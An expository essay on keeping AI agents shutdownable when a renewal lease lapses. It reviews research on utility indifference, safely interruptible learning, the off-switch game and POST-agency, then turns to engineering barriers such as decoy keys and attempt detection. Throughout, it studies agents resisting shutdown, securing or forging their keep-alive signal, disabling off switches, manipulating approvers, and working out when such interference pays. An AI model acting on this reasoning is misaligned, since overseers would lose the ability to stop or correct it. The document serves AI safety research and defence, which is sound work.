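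Thorstad compares a well-behaved agent to a dog that would like to eat something foul but drops it when told to. The comparison works less well for a default stop, because nobody tells the agent anything when a lease lapses after a network failure. An agent that obeyed every explicit order might still treat the lapse as a fault and try to help by working around it. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the motive to resist a stop, but they designed most of them for a stop button.

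### Paying the agent for a stop

An agent is "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines a method that builds on Armstrong's idea of indifference. The method raises S, the value of a stop, to equal the value of carrying on. In the example, a stop would also count as 10, so leaving the signal alone would be worth 10 whether or not the agent was stopped, and securing it would be worth 9.

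The payment has to be about right. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will pay to prevent a stop if the payment is too low and pay to cause one if it is too high. Suppose the agent in the example could also force a stop for a cost of 1. It would then leave the signal alone for any payment between about 6.7 and 11.4. If both kinds of interference cost only 0.1, the range would shrink to between about 9.7 and 10.1. Since the value of carrying on changes as the work proceeds, the method recalculates the payment for each action a:

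f(a) = E[U_N | no stop, a] − E[U_S | stop, a]

Here E means the expected value, U_N measures how well the agent does its normal work, and U_S measures how well it shuts down. The agent gets U_N if it isn't stopped and U_S + f(a) if it is. Both cases have the same expected value, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to make either more likely.

This method can treat silence as a stop signal. In the mathematical model, a stop signal is any observation on a list that the designers draw up, and the list could include "no valid renewal before the deadline" as easily as a button press, without changing the proofs.

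The side effects are more troublesome. Until a stop comes, the agent behaves as if none ever will, so it gives up nothing to prepare for one. An agent migrating a database would not record its last finished batch if doing so took any time and the record was useful only after a stop. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for construction machinery. It would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines halt when the agent itself is stopped.

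The method can also give an agent a reason to stop itself. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a device that presses its stop button after tails, it continues only after heads, so continuing is worth 10. The method then assigns the stopped runs a value of 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 instead of 5. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. A default stop makes it easier, because the agent only has to block its own keep-alive signal.

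Soares and colleagues conclude that no method they know of meets all their requirements. They offer the button as a simple model for studying the problem, not as a device to install in a real machine.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask how to interrupt such an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going out for a box therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outside work more important.

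Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make an interruption replace the agent's own action for a while, as if the agent had chosen differently. Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on the learning rule. Two common rules estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward r plus a discounted value for what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

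Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action in it, Q is the estimated value of that action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, even if an interruption prevented the agent from taking it. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed. If the best next action is worth 1 but interruptions force an action worth 0 half the time, Q-learning still uses 1, while Sarsa's estimate drifts toward 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still learns the behavior that would be best without interruptions. Sarsa does too if its updates use an action the agent would have chosen itself.

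An interruption in this scheme can start automatically, for example when a robot gets too close to a cliff, so an expired lease could trigger one too. But the interruption has to happen inside the agent. If an inference server just refuses to produce output, the refusal is part of the agent's surroundings, and the agent can learn to avoid whatever leads to it. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data may not help, because this can bias what the agent learns.

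The proofs for these two rules also assume that the agent resumes work after each interruption and keeps revisiting every situation. Early in training, some interruptions must fail to take effect so that the agent can explore situations it would otherwise not reach. A stop meant to be final doesn't fit these assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Much reward-based training of language models works this way.

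Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, which they think may need a completely different solution. A robot that people interrupt at 2 a.m. every night, for example, should first bring its work to a convenient stopping point. An agent that can read its lease's expiry time is in a similar position once renewals stop arriving. Because it knows when it will be stopped, it has time to save its work, but also to look for another way to keep running.

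### An agent that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the agent the goal of doing what is best for a person, but leave it uncertain what that is. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also propose the action and wait. A person who knows the true value will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 7. The robot keeps its off switch working because the person decides using information the robot lacks.

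This motive depends on how uncertain the robot is and how good the person's judgment is. In the example, waiting is still the best choice if the person is wrong up to 46% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it does better to act without asking once the person is wrong more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes a mistake, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

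This approach is poorly suited to stopping a system when a signal goes silent. The model deliberately separates a person's decision from a random event such as lightning, and a lapse caused by a loose connector is much like lightning. If chance alone switched the robot off 30% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.7, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and get 1.

Some lapses do carry information, because operators may have withheld a renewal on purpose. Suppose that a deliberate lapse always means the action is bad, that an accidental one means nothing, and that a fraction q of lapses are deliberate. After a lapse, carrying on is worth

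q · (−20) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − 21q

Stopping is therefore the robot's better choice only if more than one in 21 lapses is deliberate. If only one in 3,150 were deliberate, the same as the share of genuine stops in the earlier server fleet example, the robot would carry on. So frequent needless stops weaken the robot's reason to respect a stop, just as they tempt operators to bypass one.

If operators sent an explicit stop order whenever they withheld a renewal, their intention would be clear. But an agent that knew they did this would take silence without an order as a sign of a fault. Losing supervision would not persuade it to stop either, because acting unsupervised is still worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. The people who built the default stop may disagree, because they may trust the agent's estimate less than the agent does.

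### An agent with no preference about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a short run that makes three paperclips to a short run that makes two, but it has no preference between any short run and any long one. In practice, this means it chooses between the two at random.

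Thornley illustrates the idea with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. Resisting loses the agent one paperclip but makes it much more likely to run for longer.

| Choice | Total if the run is short | Total if the run is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

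An agent that maximizes its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for short and long runs. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in each case, so the agent allows it. The agent with the lease reasons the same way. Securing the signal would leave it with −1 instead of 0 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it doesn't secure the signal, and nobody has to calculate a compensating payment.

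The argument works only if resisting shutdown hinders the agent's pursuit of its goal. Thornley thinks that it nearly always does, because resources used to resist cannot go toward the goal. An exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of its own shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley suggests guarding against such accidents with several independent ways to stop the agent.

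Whether the proposal covers silence depends on how the designers define a shutdown. Thornley wants a robot to take care when crossing a road, so being hit by a car must not count as a shutdown. Designers could ensure this by defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A lapsed lease would then be like the car accident, because it would disable the agent without counting as a shutdown. The agent would compare an expected 7 with a certain 9, and use resources to secure the signal that renews its lease. To prevent this, designers would have to define the expiry of the last valid lease as a shutdown and train the agent on that definition. They would also have to decide whether a power cut or a crashed network counts as a shutdown, since a backup connection that protects the agent from ordinary faults could also keep its lease alive.

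The training method gives an agent less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried it on game-playing agents and language models, which learned to vary the length while still doing their tasks well. In tests where the language models could give something up to influence the timing of a shutdown, training reduced the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. In theory, a fully trained agent would never do this, but these models still did it too often for anyone to rely on the training alone.

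Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. In a simple game where pressing a button allows more time to collect coins, they press it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. They can also be reckless, as Thornley acknowledges. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down early, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down early, and will make another $100 if it keeps running. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft only $3, but the agent steals because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal, which helps if the harm is small enough to repair afterward.

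### Keeping the signal out of reach

None of these methods yet guarantees that an agent will leave its keep-alive signal alone, so engineers also have to limit what the agent can do to the signal. The system that checks the lease should be separate from the agent's harness, possibly in the chip itself. The signing key should be on a machine the agent has no credentials for.

An agent can affect more than its credentials directly allow. One that maintains a company's infrastructure might alter the permission service through a routine software update, so people should review every change to that service. The agent can also influence the staff who approve renewals if they rely on its own reports, so they should use records that other systems keep.

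Making interference difficult may be enough when little is at stake. If an attempt to secure the signal succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt changes nothing, the agent in the first example gains from trying when 3s is greater than 1, which means s is above about 33%. If its task were worth 1,000, it would gain from trying when s is above about 0.3%.

Detection works much better. If every failed attempt leads to an immediate stop, the agent with the task worth 10 gains from trying only when its chance of success is above 80%. For the task worth 1,000, the threshold is still about 70%, and it never falls below 70% however valuable the task, because an agent that fails loses the 70% chance it had of finishing anyway. A permission service should therefore report every failed attempt to forge or extend a lease, and each report should automatically stop the job. Operators could also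 leave decoy signing keys where an agent might find them, and stop any job that used one. An agent that suspected a decoy would also have a reason not to use the real key.

The risk of detection does little to deter an agent that expects to be stopped anyway. If the agent thinks its lease is 95% likely to lapse, it has little to lose, and for the task worth 10 the threshold falls to 15%. Operators who have decided to stop an agent should therefore cut it off immediately instead of letting its lease run out, unless it needs the time to finish something safely.

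Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on barriers of this kind. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to work against the heating coil. A system smarter than its designers might find a gap they had missed, so Soares and colleagues would rather build one that never has a reason to look for gaps. For a default stop, however, barriers have the advantage of working the same way whether or not the agent understands silence as an instruction to stop.

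The same barrier may hold against one model and fail against the next. Before a company relies on its stop to contain a new model, it should have the model try to defeat the stop in an isolated copy of the system. Human security testers should try too, because the model might not show everything it can do.
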